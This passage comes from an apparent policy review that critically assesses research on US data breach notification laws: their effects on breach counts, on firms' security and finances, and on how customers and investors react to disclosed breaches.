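or about −0.27 to +0.19, which corresponds to a fall of 24 percent or a rise of 21 percent. A law that prevented one breach in every five or ten would be compatible with this result. For records, the interval runs from a fall of 71 percent to a rise of 356 percent, so the estimate says almost nothing about whether the laws reduced the amount of data exposed.

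A study's precision also determines how large an effect it is likely to detect. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. By that rule, the laws would have had to prevent about 28 percent of breaches, or 86 percent of exposed records, for the researchers to have had that chance of detecting the effect. Few supporters of the laws would have predicted effects that large.

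The claim of precision rests mainly on an equivalence test. This checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test checks whether they rule out an effect of zero. The researcher therefore has to decide first how large an effect must be to matter. Vaaler and Greenwood used the same threshold as for identity theft, 36 percent of a standard deviation, which they took from work by Erin Hartman and Daniel Hidalgo on checking that comparison groups are alike. A threshold chosen for that purpose may not suit judging whether a policy did any good.

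For exposed records it is not sensible at all. A state may lose almost no records in one year and millions in another, so the logarithm has a standard deviation of 4.83, equivalent to a 125-fold difference. The threshold is 36 percent of that, or 1.74, and

e^(−1.74) − 1 = −82%

A law that prevented 80 percent of all exposed records would therefore count as having no meaningful effect. Vaaler and Greenwood also compare only their central estimates with the threshold, but an equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval to fall within it. They call both results precise nulls, but only the interval for all laws (−1.22 to +1.52) meets this requirement. The interval for laws with a private right of action extends beyond the threshold, from −1.17 to +2.62.

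The test for the number of breaches has a different problem. It compares a coefficient and a threshold that are on different scales. The threshold is 6.75 breaches, which is 36 percent of the standard deviation of breaches per state per year (18.75). Vaaler and Greenwood compare this with their coefficient of −0.039, which they interpret as a change in the absolute number of breaches. But a Poisson coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the expected number. On that scale, 6.75 would mean that a law multiplied breaches by about 850, so no realistic estimate could have failed the test.

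The comparison can be roughly corrected by converting the percentages to numbers of breaches. Nine thousand breaches over 765 observations is about 12 per state per year, so a 4 percent fall is about half a breach a year, and the confidence interval runs from roughly three fewer breaches to two or three more. This whole range is within 6.75, so the result also passes when both are measured in breaches. But 6.75 is more than half of the average state's yearly breaches, so a law that halved them would still have counted as ineffective.

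Vaaler and Greenwood also estimated the effect separately for each year before and after a law, and say that none of the estimates reached 10 percent of the threshold. This is inconsistent with their own figures. For records, 10 percent of the threshold is 0.17, and 11 of the 15 yearly estimates for all laws are larger than that in absolute value. One estimate for laws with a private right of action, four years before adoption, is −5.87, more than three times the full threshold in absolute value. The yearly estimates are also very uncertain. For records exposed more than ten years after adoption, the interval runs from a fall of 96 percent to a nearly 18-fold increase.

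The study also assigned laws to states at random 1,000 times and compared the resulting estimates with the real ones. For the number of breaches, the random estimates had a standard deviation of 0.277. Imaginary laws therefore often appeared to change breaches by a quarter or more, so a real reduction of that size would have been hard to distinguish from chance. This confirms that the real estimate could be due to chance, but it does not show that the true effect is small.

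Vaaler and Greenwood acknowledge much of this late in their article, and they urge caution about concluding that the laws failed to reduce breaches. They estimated that a reliable test of breach numbers would need between 2.6 and 5.5 times as much data. With one observation per year from each of 51 jurisdictions, that would mean 39 to 82 years of data. Waiting would not help much anyway, because every state now has a law and there will be no new adoptions to study.

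They are somewhat reassured that the estimate for records is positive, the opposite of what legislators intended. But that estimate is only about a fifth of its standard error, so its sign is very little evidence of the effect's direction. The estimate for the number of breaches is negative.

### Gaps in the breach list

The Clearinghouse drew on state agencies, the federal health department, news reports and a website that tracks breaches. It had the largest public list linking breaches to particular states, but its coverage has changed over time and differs between states.

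In *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023), Avanzi, Tan and colleagues trace much of this to requirements to notify state attorneys general. Washington added this requirement in July 2015. Like California, it did so long after passing its original law. Almost 10 percent of the entries on the list come from California's attorney general, so a change in that state's rules can noticeably alter the national count.

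States also differ in which breaches must be reported. Indiana requires organisations to report every breach that affects its residents, while Washington requires a report only when a breach affects more than 500 residents. Avanzi and colleagues found that, as a result, only 7 percent of the breaches Indiana published affected more than 500 of its residents, compared with 90 percent in Washington. A count that combines the two states gives a misdirected email in Indiana the same weight as a large hack in Washington. A regression with a separate term for each state adjusts for this kind of difference if it is permanent, but not if it begins partway through the period.

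According to Avanzi and colleagues, the list contains few breaches reported after 2018 and none after 2019, and they cite Li and Mamon's view that it is reliable only until 2017. New Mexico, Alabama and South Dakota adopted their laws only in 2017 and 2018, so almost all the data Vaaler and Greenwood had on those states after adoption comes from the years in which the list was least complete.

The Clearinghouse usually lists a breach at a shared supplier only once. When hackers entered a hotel booking system run by the travel technology company Sabre in 2017, each business that used the system had to report the breach, and attorneys general listed the businesses separately. The Clearinghouse made a single entry under Sabre's name. Counting this way understates how many organisations lost control of their customers' data, and the undercount grows as firms move their records to outside providers.

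The list also omits the date of each breach. Vaaler and Greenwood cite a 2021 IBM estimate that firms took an average of 287 days to identify and contain a breach. In annual data, many breaches that happened before a state's law took effect will therefore appear to have happened afterward.

Its figures for the number of records are weaker still. Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu used a newer version of the list in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) and found 84,631 reports for 2008 to 2021. More than half were duplicates, mostly because organisations had reported the same breach to several states. Of the 38,424 breaches that remained, 15,732 (41 percent) were listed with zero records exposed, in most cases probably because the number was unknown. They also found 730 breaches in the federal health department's records that were missing from the list, and 7,372 for which the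 two sources gave different numbers of records.

The newer version has about four times as many breaches as the one Vaaler and Greenwood used, though the two cover different periods. If the older version had a similar share of unknown sizes, a state could have several serious breaches in a year but appear to have lost hardly any records. This helps explain why the confidence interval for records is so wide.

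### How the data could produce opposite answers

In both studies, the reporting effect pushes the estimate up, which makes the laws look less effective at reducing breaches. If a law reduces breaches by 15 percent but raises the share recorded by 15 percent, the number of recorded breaches falls by only about 2 percent, since 0.85 × 1.15 ≈ 0.98.

Vaaler and Greenwood consider it very unlikely that the two effects would cancel out so neatly, but they need not cancel exactly, because the interval runs from −24 to +21 percent. If the laws raised the share of breaches that were recorded by 25 percent, the estimated 4 percent fall in recorded breaches would imply a 23 percent fall in actual ones.

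There is good reason to expect a reporting effect of at least that size. When Australia replaced voluntary notification with a mandatory scheme, notifications rose by 712 percent within a year, according to figures cited by Avanzi and colleagues. American states probably saw a smaller jump, since many firms already had to notify customers in California. Vaaler and Greenwood themselves cite a working paper by Bernold Nieuwesteeg, who used the Clearinghouse list for 2005 to 2012 and found that the laws significantly increased notifications.

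The best check on this problem is their separate estimate for health care, where many of the records come from the federal health department and depend less on state law. They found no significant fall there either. But federal rules already required health care organisations to disclose breaches for much of the period, and many state laws exempt organisations that comply with those rules. Any real benefit of a state law should therefore be smallest in health care, as should its effect on reporting.

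The reporting effect may also have distorted the state totals more than the counts for individual firms. A large breach at a publicly traded company is likely to become news even without a notification law, while a small one at a clinic or a college may become public only because a law requires it. If Kim and colleagues studied mainly large companies, the laws would have affected the completeness of their breach data less, and a real reduction would have been easier to see. Any remaining reporting effect would have led them to underestimate the reduction.

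Fourteen states began publishing breach notices during the period, which also distorts the estimate. By Vaaler and Greenwood's dates, only Hawaii did so in the year its law took effect, and the other 13 began between three and 13 years later. The extra entries in those later years make a state look worse under its law than before it, which pushes the estimate up. But the same states also serve as the comparison for states that adopted laws later. When their recorded breaches jump, the late adopters look better by contrast, which pushes the estimate down. The net direction is unclear. Leaving out breach records that came from attorneys general should remove most of this distortion, and doing so did not reveal a significant effect, but it cannot remove a reporting effect that reaches the list through the press.

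Assigning breaches to the state where a firm has its headquarters tends to push estimates towards zero, because the law that applies is the one where the customers live. Vaaler and Greenwood tried to address this by excluding S&P 500 firms, and their results hardly changed. This only partly solves the problem, since many smaller companies also have customers in every state.

They also argue that effects that spread across state lines should not have hidden a fall in breaches, because they did detect an early fall in identity theft. The comparison is poor because the FTC records a theft in the state where the victim lives, which is also the state whose law protects the victim. The breach list may record the same event in a different state. Warning letters can also reduce theft among recipients without changing anything at the firm.

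Kim and colleagues needed to compare against firms that were not subject to any law, but such firms are hard to identify because many companies in states without a law already had to comply with California's. If the comparison group included those companies, the estimated effect would be too small, so this problem cannot explain why Kim and colleagues found a reduction.

The starting date of the list matters most for the state totals. California's law was already two years old when the list began, and Vaaler and Greenwood count 11 other states that adopted theirs in 2005. The list has no data from the years before these 12 states adopted their laws, so they can't be used in a before-and-after comparison. If the early laws, together with the publicity about ChoicePoint, did most to change firms' behaviour, the study misses the largest effect. A study of individual firms that relied on this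 list would have the same gap.

What the missing years leave behind is mostly the comparison with states that already had laws, which also weakened the identity theft results. For exposed records, Vaaler and Greenwood's estimate depends heavily on the kind of comparison:

| Comparison | Weight | Estimated change in records |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier adopters with states that had no law yet | 15% | −78% |
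| Later adopters with earlier adopters | 47% | +80% |
| New adopters with states that had a law from the start of the data | 38% | +28% |

The overall rise of 16 percent is an average of these conflicting figures, calculated on the logarithmic scale. The comparison with states that had no law yet, which is the least open to distortion, shows a large fall, but this is not good evidence that the laws worked, because it has no published standard error and estimates for records vary widely. The study's estimate using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method also shows no clear drop in records. Still, an average of −78 and +80 percent is weak evidence that the true effect is close to zero.

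Most of these faults would hide a benefit, which makes Kim and colleagues' finding of a reduction more credible. But some could create a false reduction. Avanzi and colleagues note that the list's entries for organisations outside health care declined markedly after 2012, and they suspect that data collection had worsened. If coverage declined faster in some states than in others, breaches could appear to fall after a state adopted a law even if the true number had not changed. A false reduction could also arise if legislators acted after an unusually bad year, since breaches would probably have fallen back anyway. Vaaler and Greenwood's yearly estimates show no sign of a rise in breaches before adoption, but they are too imprecise to rule one out.

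The two findings may not conflict at all, because they describe different organisations. State totals include schools, hospitals, public agencies and small businesses. Suppose that the firms Kim and colleagues studied account for a fifth of recorded breaches, and that the laws reduced breaches at those firms by 20 percent and had no effect elsewhere. The state totals would then fall by

0.2 × 20% = 4%

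which happens to be Vaaler and Greenwood's estimate. Studying individual firms would reveal the reduction, while in the state totals it would be lost among the ordinary variation from year to year.

If large companies had produced the whole reduction, leaving out the S&P 500 should have moved the state totals' estimate closer to zero, but the estimate went from −4 to −5 percent. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the change is much too small to mean anything and most publicly traded companies are not in the index.

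A modest reduction at firms with a lot of customer data is therefore plausible, though its size is uncertain. Across all organisations, the evidence is against a fall of much more than a quarter in recorded breaches, but it is considerably weaker for actual breaches. Avanzi and colleagues used better records, from reports to the attorneys general of eight states, which show when each breach happened. They found that breaches were roughly stable until 2020 and then increased. However, states collected those reports only once the law required them, so the data include no period without a law for comparison.

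## What firms changed in their security

Several researchers have avoided the problems of counting breaches by looking at what firms did, such as how promptly they updated their software and whether they encrypted their data. Most found that firms responded to the laws. But some responses protect a firm from the cost of disclosing a breach without doing much to protect its customers' data.

### The age of web server software

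Every website uses a web server, a program that sends pages to visitors. Developers regularly release new versions that fix security holes, and a firm that is slow to install them leaves known holes open to hackers. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) used this delay to measure how careful firms were about security.

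A web server usually sends the name and version number of its software along with each page. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves copies of websites, keeps this information too. Murciano-Goroff collected it monthly, where possible, for 213,810 American companies with more than 50 employees, and looked up when each version came out. If a firm was running a June 2003 version in June 2004, its software was 12 months old.

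He then tested the effect of California's law, which no other state copied until 2005. To deal with the residence problem, he kept only businesses whose customers live nearby, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, and left out those in states bordering California. A florist in Ohio is unlikely to hold data on Californians, so the law gave it no new duty, which makes it a fair comparison for a florist in California. He also used only data from after July 2002, when news of a security bug in Apache, the most popular web server, led many firms to update at once.

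Among about 14,000 firms that used Apache, he estimated that the law made Californian firms' software 0.33 months (about ten days) newer than it would otherwise have been. The average age was 19.4 months, so this is a reduction of 1.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.0 percent). Some firms hid their version number. The estimated reduction was 2.7 percent if they were all running the latest version, and 1.9 percent if their software was of average age.

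Even this small effect is less certain than the interval suggests. All the firms subject to the law were in one state, so anything else that changed in California at the time could look like an effect of the law. The usual standard errors are also unreliable when only one state changes its law. One estimate in the paper has an implausibly small standard error of 0.003 months, or about two hours. Murciano-Goroff also compared California with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it, a method called synthetic control. The average effect was similar, at a quarter of a month, but not statistically significant. Firms using Microsoft's web server showed no significant change either, though that software showed only its major version number, so smaller security updates were invisible.

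Murciano-Goroff concludes that larger firms responded most, but his figures for firm size are inconsistent. They imply that software became 0.49 months newer at smaller firms and 1.53 months newer at firms with more than 250 employees. The average for all firms should lie between those two numbers, but it is only 0.33. The figures would be consistent if the estimated difference between large and small firms had the wrong sign and about 15 percent of the Californian firms were large. In that case, large firms' software would have become about half a month older.

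The study also gives some idea of how much newer software matters. Between 2005 and 2018, firms with older Apache software were more likely to appear on the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list as victims of hacking. Murciano-Goroff writes that each additional month of age raised the odds of a hack by 18.5 percent. But his regression uses the logarithm of age, so the 18.5 percent applies when the age is multiplied by about 2.7. Software that is 1.7 percent newer would reduce the odds by only

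1 − 0.983^0.17 ≈ 0.3%

even if old software were the whole reason for the difference.

The law could have had a larger effect than this if firms that updated their servers sooner also became more careful in other ways. A web server's age is not a measure of the risk from lost laptops, dishonest employees or databases that are not connected to the website, and some firms pay another company to install their updates. The sample also leaves out national retailers and other firms with customers in many states, which hold the most personal data and had the most to fear from disclosure. The study is therefore good evidence that local businesses did not greatly change how they maintained their websites, but weak evidence about data protection in general.

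### What security officers reported

Interviews can cover the parts of a firm's security that outsiders cannot see. In December 2007 the Samuelson Clinic, a technology law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, released a study based on a literature review and interviews with seven security officers. The officers came from various industries, according to *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007), a notice from TRUST, one of the study's funders.

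Schneier (2007), in *Security-Breach Notification Laws*, quotes findings that having to notify the public led organisations to adopt stronger security, regardless of the risk of identity theft and of whether consumers paid attention to the notification letters. Security officers said the duty gave them the power to introduce encryption, auditing and new controls on who could see data. The duty also made departments cooperate, because organisations now had to monitor access to their data to detect and report breaches.

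The officers also learned from other organisations' breaches. Some sent their staff summaries of news reports with lessons from each incident, and some organisations fixed weaknesses in their own systems after reading about a breach at an organisation with similar systems.

Seven interviews can show how a law changes an organisation, but not how often. The officers may not have been typical, and they had reason to speak well of a law that helped them win arguments over budgets. They also could not know what their organisations would have done without it. Still, their account makes it plausible that the laws had effects that web server data could not detect.

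### The exemption for encrypted data

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, which is why most breach notification laws exempt encrypted data. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) examined the 41 laws in force at the end of 2008. Of these, 26 exempted encrypted data even if a thief also had the key, ten withdrew the exemption if the key had been compromised, and five did not explicitly exempt encrypted data.

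Miller and Tucker tested whether blanket exemptions led hospitals to encrypt, using an annual survey of the software at 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. Some state laws did not apply to hospitals that were already subject to HIPAA. These states provide a check, because an exemption from a duty that hospitals did not have should not have affected whether they encrypted. The table shows the share of hospitals that used encryption.

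| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Law covers hospitals, blanket exemption | 38% | 52% |
| Law covers hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 54% |
| Law excludes hospitals, blanket exemption | 47% | 54% |
| Law excludes hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 58% |

Among hospitals covered by the law, encryption use rose by about ten percentage points more in states with a blanket exemption than in other states. The exemption made almost no difference for hospitals the law didn't cover. This is the clearest evidence that a breach notification law changed a specific security practice. But the effect may be smaller than ten points, because the hospitals with the larger increase started well behind the others and might have caught up anyway.

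Security officers gave similar accounts. In 2008 and 2009, Thaw and other Berkeley researchers interviewed nine of them at large organisations, including a bank or similar financial company, a telecommunications company and several health care businesses (Thaw, 2014, *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*). Five of the nine said breach notification laws played a substantial part in their security decisions, although the interviewers had not asked about the laws specifically. One officer said the laws had caused their large health care organisation to encrypt 40,000 laptops in a very short time.

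Encrypting laptops protects the people whose data are on them, but it may not be the best use of a security budget. A health care security officer told Thaw that the organisation had been building up the tools and skills to resist increasingly sophisticated attacks on its network, but the notification laws shifted its investment to encryption. The new rule was "If it moves, encrypt it", with little thought about whether anyone used the data. Thaw argues that the exemption for encrypted data also appealed to senior managers because they could easily check whether staff had complied, whereas judging the risk of a network attack required expertise they did not have.

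A hypothetical example shows how the exemption can produce this result. Each year, a hospital loses six laptops and has four cases in which employees misuse patient records. The hospital pays $100,000 for each incident it must disclose. A lost laptop does patients an average of $50,000 in harm, since most thieves only want to sell the machine, while a case of misuse does an average of $400,000. The hospital can afford either to encrypt its laptops, which would make their data useless to a thief, or to install access controls, which would prevent two of the four cases of misuse.

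| | Disclosure costs avoided, with exemption | Disclosure costs avoided, without exemption | Harm to patients prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt laptops | $600,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Install access controls | $200,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

With the exemption, encryption saves the hospital three times as much as access controls do, although it prevents less than half as much harm. Without the exemption, encrypting would save the hospital nothing on disclosure, and it would choose access controls. Removing the exemption would not always help, because a hospital whose main problem was lost laptops would then have little reason to encrypt them. The exemption distorts a firm's choice when the incidents it can most cheaply exempt from disclosure are not the ones that do the most harm.

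It is unclear how often this happens. Only one officer described investment moving away from network security, and the officers in the Samuelson Clinic's study said the laws had helped them introduce access controls as well as encryption. The two sets of interviews are also not fully independent, because both came from Berkeley and TRUST helped fund both.

Encryption does not protect against some threats. Miller and Tucker describe an employee of the mortgage company Countrywide who, between 2006 and 2008, downloaded the records of up to two million customers and potential customers to sell to mortgage brokers. Countrywide had advertised its use of encryption, but encryption offered no protection against someone with access to readable data. At a hospital in the Detroit area, a thief stole a laptop with details of 28,400 patients from the car of a nurse who had kept the username and password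 with the computer.

Miller and Tucker also found that hospitals that used encryption had more publicised breaches. Encryption was associated with an increase of 0.4 percentage points in a hospital's annual chance of a publicised breach (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65), or about a fifth of the average chance of 1.9 percent. The additional breaches involved lost equipment and fraud by employees, while thefts showed no clear change. Miller and Tucker suggest that employees may take less care of a laptop they believe is secure, and that managers may neglect other controls.

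Hospitals with more sensitive data might be more likely both to encrypt it and to lose it, which would produce the same pattern even if encryption did no harm. Miller and Tucker therefore used the exemptions again. A state's exemption gives its hospitals a reason to encrypt that is unrelated to their own risk of a breach, so any additional breaches that follow should be due to encryption. They estimated that encryption raised the risk of a breach by 1.5 percentage points, which would more than double the risk for a hospital that had not encrypted its data.

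An effect that large is hard to believe. The four years of data contain only about 330 cases of a hospital with a publicised breach, and the survey recorded only whether a hospital used encryption, not how much of its data it encrypted. Hospitals that install encryption may also start keeping better track of their equipment, and so notice more losses. However, the exemption lets hospitals keep quiet about the loss of encrypted data, which should have pushed the estimate in the opposite direction. The result also held when Miller and Tucker left out breaches found in official state records. Their study is therefore fair evidence that encryption did not reduce the number of publicised breaches, but not that it caused more of them.

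The study also does not measure harm. Encryption can keep a thief from reading the data on a stolen laptop, though it does not prevent the theft. A hospital could therefore have as many breaches as before while its patients suffered less from them.

### Cash reserves and other financial responses

Finance researchers use the state laws to study how companies respond to increased risk, because a company that can no longer conceal a breach is more exposed to its costs. Such a company can improve its security or set aside money to pay for the consequences.

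*Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* (Boasiako and Keefe, 2021) found that companies set more money aside after their home state adopted a notification law. The study used 56,646 annual observations of publicly traded American companies from 1997 to 2015, excluding financial companies and utilities. Holdings of cash and easily sold investments rose by 0.76 percent of a company's total assets. The average company held about 20 percent of its assets in this form, so its reserves grew by 3.8 percent. The increase was concentrated among companies that were small, young or paid no dividends, which usually find it harder to raise money in an emergency.

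Companies that disclosed a breach became even more cautious. Their cash holdings were higher by about 3 percent of assets, and they raised less money from lenders and shareholders. They cut capital expenditure and bought fewer companies.

This suggests that companies became more cautious with money, but it does not show that their security improved. Cash held in reserve can pay for lawyers and settlements after a breach, but it is not being spent on preventing one. The measure of capital expenditure does not separate security from other investment, so breached companies may have spent more on security while cutting back elsewhere, or they may have cut both.

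The best finance evidence that firms improved their security comes from Ashraf and Sunder's *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (2023). They argue that the laws reduced the risk to shareholders by encouraging managers to reduce their companies' exposure to cyberattacks. According to Boasiako and Keefe, they focused on the cost of equity, which is the return investors demand for holding a company's shares. But larger cash reserves can also make a company safer for shareholders, so a lower cost of equity does not by itself show that customers' data were safer.

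Other studies found responses that had little to do with protecting data. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024) found that the laws increased the risk of a crash in a company's share price. Managers appeared to hold back bad news because they feared investors would overreact to a breach they had to disclose. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2021) reports that company insiders sold shares faster and at a greater profit after the laws took effect, though less so in states with stricter laws.

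Song (2026), in *The Effect of Data Breach Disclosure Laws on Analysts' Forecasts*, found that analysts predicted companies' earnings more accurately after the laws and disagreed with one another less. Better information for investors could explain this without any change in security. Song also reports that Liu and Ni (2024), in *Ordeal by innocence in the big-data era*, found that companies patented less and manipulated their short-term earnings more through business decisions, which can include cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward.

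The residence problem is especially serious for these studies because publicly traded companies often have customers in many states. Boasiako and Keefe treat each company as if only its home state's law mattered, and they reason that this makes their estimate too low. But if many companies already had to comply with other states' laws, something else is also more likely to have caused the rise in cash.

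The researchers tested for other causes by randomly assigning companies to states, and states to adoption years, and the effect disappeared. But random assignment would also remove the effect of anything else that happened in a state around the time it adopted its law, so the test cannot rule out other causes. Studies have also used the same few dozen adoption dates to examine many outcomes, from cash holdings to analysts' forecasts, and some of those outcomes would show a significant effect by chance.

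## How customers and investors respond to a disclosed breach

Simitian hoped that "shame" would improve security, but shame costs a breached company money only if customers leave or investors sell their shares. Notification letters protect only people who take precautions. Someone may do one without the other, for example by freezing a credit report but continuing to shop at the same store.

### The Home Depot study

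In September 2014 Home Depot, the largest home improvement retailer in the United States, acknowledged that criminals had stolen 56 million credit and debit card numbers over several months. The company apparently did not know about the theft until a journalist reported it. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, used this breach to test whether customers punish a company that loses their data. They obtained records of debit card purchases that one large bank processed for 302 stores in five states, covering 20 weeks beginning nine weeks before the disclosure.

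The breach affected every Home Depot store, so the researchers had no unaffected stores for comparison. Instead, they compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the company's main competitor, with 114 that were farther away. They reasoned that customers could leave more easily when a Lowe's was nearby, so sales should have fallen more at those stores if customers were leaving because of the breach.

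The estimated difference in sales was zero, with a standard error of 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 16 percent to a rise of 19 percent. This result can't rule out a 10 percent loss of sales, which a retailer would notice. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise, a rise of 1 percent with an interval from −5 to +7 percent. The sales results were similar when Hydari and colleagues replaced the three-mile cut-off with others between one and six miles.

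The comparison measures only how much more sales fell at stores near a Lowe's than at other stores. If the breach reduced sales by 6 percent at stores near a Lowe's and by 4 percent at the others, the method would show a fall of about 2 percent, although the company had lost about 5 percent overall. Customers without a Lowe's nearby could still drive further, use a local hardware shop or put off a project. The data also end 11 weeks after the disclosure began, which is a short time for purchases that many people make only occasionally.

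Hydari and colleagues conclude that breach notification laws may be ineffective, because the laws are supposed to work mainly by making companies fear losing customers. That is a lot to infer from one company. Home Depot's customers also had little reason to leave. Under federal law, a card issuer must show that a disputed credit card charge was authorised, so customers rarely pay for this kind of fraud. Switching to Lowe's also would not have protected a card number that had already been stolen.

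The study's result still suggests that surveys overstate how many customers leave after a breach. Changnon reported in *Retailers Affected by Data Breaches May See Decline in Holiday Traffic* that nearly half of Americans surveyed said there was a good chance they would avoid stores such as Target and Home Depot after their breaches. If anywhere near half of Home Depot's customers had switched to a nearby Lowe's, the study would easily have detected it.

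### Spending at other companies

Studies of other breaches have found that customers do react, but usually not for long. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) had a better comparison group than the Home Depot study because it examined a breach that exposed the data of only some of a retailer's customers. According to Hydari and colleagues' summary, affected customers spent less through the breached sales channel, but many moved to the retailer's other channels. Regular customers reacted less than others, and the effect faded with time.

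*Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* reports a similar pattern in India. After a breach at a food delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9 percent relative to cash payments, but the gap had disappeared three months later. Few customers left, and reactions to breaches at a bank and an online grocer were even weaker. Some customers evidently worried about their payment details but responded by paying in cash, which costs the company much less than losing the sale.

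The effect on revenue was also brief after a hospitality industry breach that exposed more than 380 million customer records. According to Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, the company's revenue declined for about two months before recovering. Trust seems to recover too. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* describes research on Facebook users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained users' data. Victims lost more trust in Facebook than other users did, but the difference had largely disappeared within six months.

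Medical data may be an exception. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* describes work by Ke, Wang and Foutz, who used location data to track people's responses to a health care breach. Some patients changed providers, even though this is much harder than changing shops. Patients may take such a breach more seriously because a medical history, unlike a card number, can't be replaced.

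The strongest evidence of a lasting loss of business comes from *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021). The study compared companies that had lost customers' financial information to hackers with similar companies that had not, over the three years before and after each attack. Sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points at the hacked companies relative to the others, mainly at large companies and retailers. At that rate, a retailer that had been growing by 5 percent a year would grow by less than 2 percent.

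This estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, however, and the separate estimates for each year after an attack are not significant. Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019), in *Much Ado about Nothing*, found no difference in later accounting performance between breached companies and similar ones. Ko and Dorantes, cited by Romanosky and colleagues, found that breached companies' sales rose relative to those of other companies over the following year. A large and lasting loss of customers therefore seems unusual, though a small one would be hard to detect in annual accounts.

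### Share prices

Home Depot's share price rose by 2 percent after it disclosed its breach, and some commentators took this as a sign of "breach fatigue". But Dark Reading's *Nearly Half Of Consumers Will Punish Breached Retailers During Holidays* pointed out that the whole market might have been rising. Researchers use event studies to account for such market-wide movements.

An event study estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market and uses this to predict their return around the date of an announcement. The difference between the actual and predicted returns, called the abnormal return, is the estimated effect of the news.

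Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, applied this method to breaches of all kinds at publicly traded companies, including lost laptops and careless handling of data. Kamiya and colleagues considered only hacks that exposed personal information. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, used news reports to identify a wider range of incidents, including data breaches, ransomware attacks and software flaws.

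| Study | Incidents | Average abnormal return | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisti and colleagues | 79, from 2000 to early 2006 | −0.6% over two days | Not significant once a third day is included |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165, from 2005 to 2017 | −0.8% over three days | Significant only where financial information was lost |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167, from 2012 to 2022 | −0.7% to −0.9% over three days | Not significant after statistical corrections |

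The estimates are similar, and all are small compared with the ordinary movements of a share price. The effect also varied widely between companies. In the data that Acquisti and colleagues used, 42 percent of companies did better than predicted on the day of the announcement, while a few did very badly. The average return was −2.7 percent for the nine breaches that affected more than 500,000 people, but slightly positive for those that affected fewer than 100,000. ChoicePoint's shares fell by 18 percent within a few weeks of its disclosure but had recovered a year later.

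Other studies mostly agree that the average fall is small. Richardson and colleagues put it at less than 0.3 percent and found that it disappeared within days, except after a few catastrophic breaches. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Cyber Data Breaches and Their Resulting Effects* covers almost 4,000 breaches around the world from 1990 to 2019 and found a significant fall, though smaller than in many early studies. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* found no significant fall.

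Maréchal and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overstated their certainty. The usual calculation treats each incident as independent evidence, but the shares of similar companies tend to move together, and prices become more volatile around important news. The average fall in share price appeared statistically significant, or nearly so, until they corrected for both problems and found it was well within the range that chance could produce.

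The corrections make the estimate less certain but barely change its size, so a fall of 0.8 percent is still the best guess, and the results do not show that investors ignore breaches. The correction for shares moving together may also have been too severe, because it matters most when incidents happen on the same dates, and these were spread over about a decade. Data breaches had a larger effect than the other types of incident, at −1.3 percent, but this was only weakly significant, and the researchers tested 11 types. They also highlight an average loss of 5.2 percent in the health sector, which is not significant in their results.

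Some investors may react before a breach is announced. *Do security breaches matter?* reports that returns were typically negative just before the media covered a breach and positive just afterwards, often more than reversing the fall. If the news had leaked, an event study starting on the announcement day would miss the initial fall and might record only the recovery.

Companies can also weaken the reaction by choosing when to announce a breach. Foerderer and Schuetz's *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* uses the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how busy the news was on each day from 2008 to 2018. Breach announcements rose 4.4 percent for each standard deviation increase in the busyness that companies could have predicted. Companies were more likely to announce on such days when a breach was severe, had an internal cause, or exposed health data or login details.

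The median company lost $347 million in market value if it announced a breach on an average news day, but only $85 million if the news was one standard deviation busier. Event studies therefore measure the response to breaches that companies have partly hidden, and the response to well-publicised ones should be larger. The timing also suggests that managers fear disclosure, since they would otherwise have no reason to choose busy news days.

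Foerderer and Schuetz want legislators to cut the disclosure deadline from 30 days to three, according to INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers*. A three-day limit would leave companies little time to wait for a busy news day. But companies often don't know the extent of a breach that soon. Acquisti and colleagues observed that the first announcement was often vague and that later ones usually revealed a larger breach. Legislators who set a three-day limit would therefore have to accept less complete notices.

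### What people do with notices

Few people took up ChoicePoint's offer of free credit monitoring, and in an FTC survey 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored notification letters. The share of all recipients who ignore letters may be lower, because a survey of victims leaves out people who avoided identity theft by acting on a letter.

*How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (2017), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, offers better evidence, drawn from credit records. After a breach, some people whose data had been exposed monitored and froze their credit files. But they kept using their existing credit cards as before and did not change lenders. People who had only heard about the breach in the news hardly reacted.

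Some people protect themselves when a breach affects them personally, and a letter is often the only way they can find out. But neither they nor the wider public punished lenders by taking their business elsewhere. A law could therefore reduce identity theft a little without giving companies much reason to improve their security.

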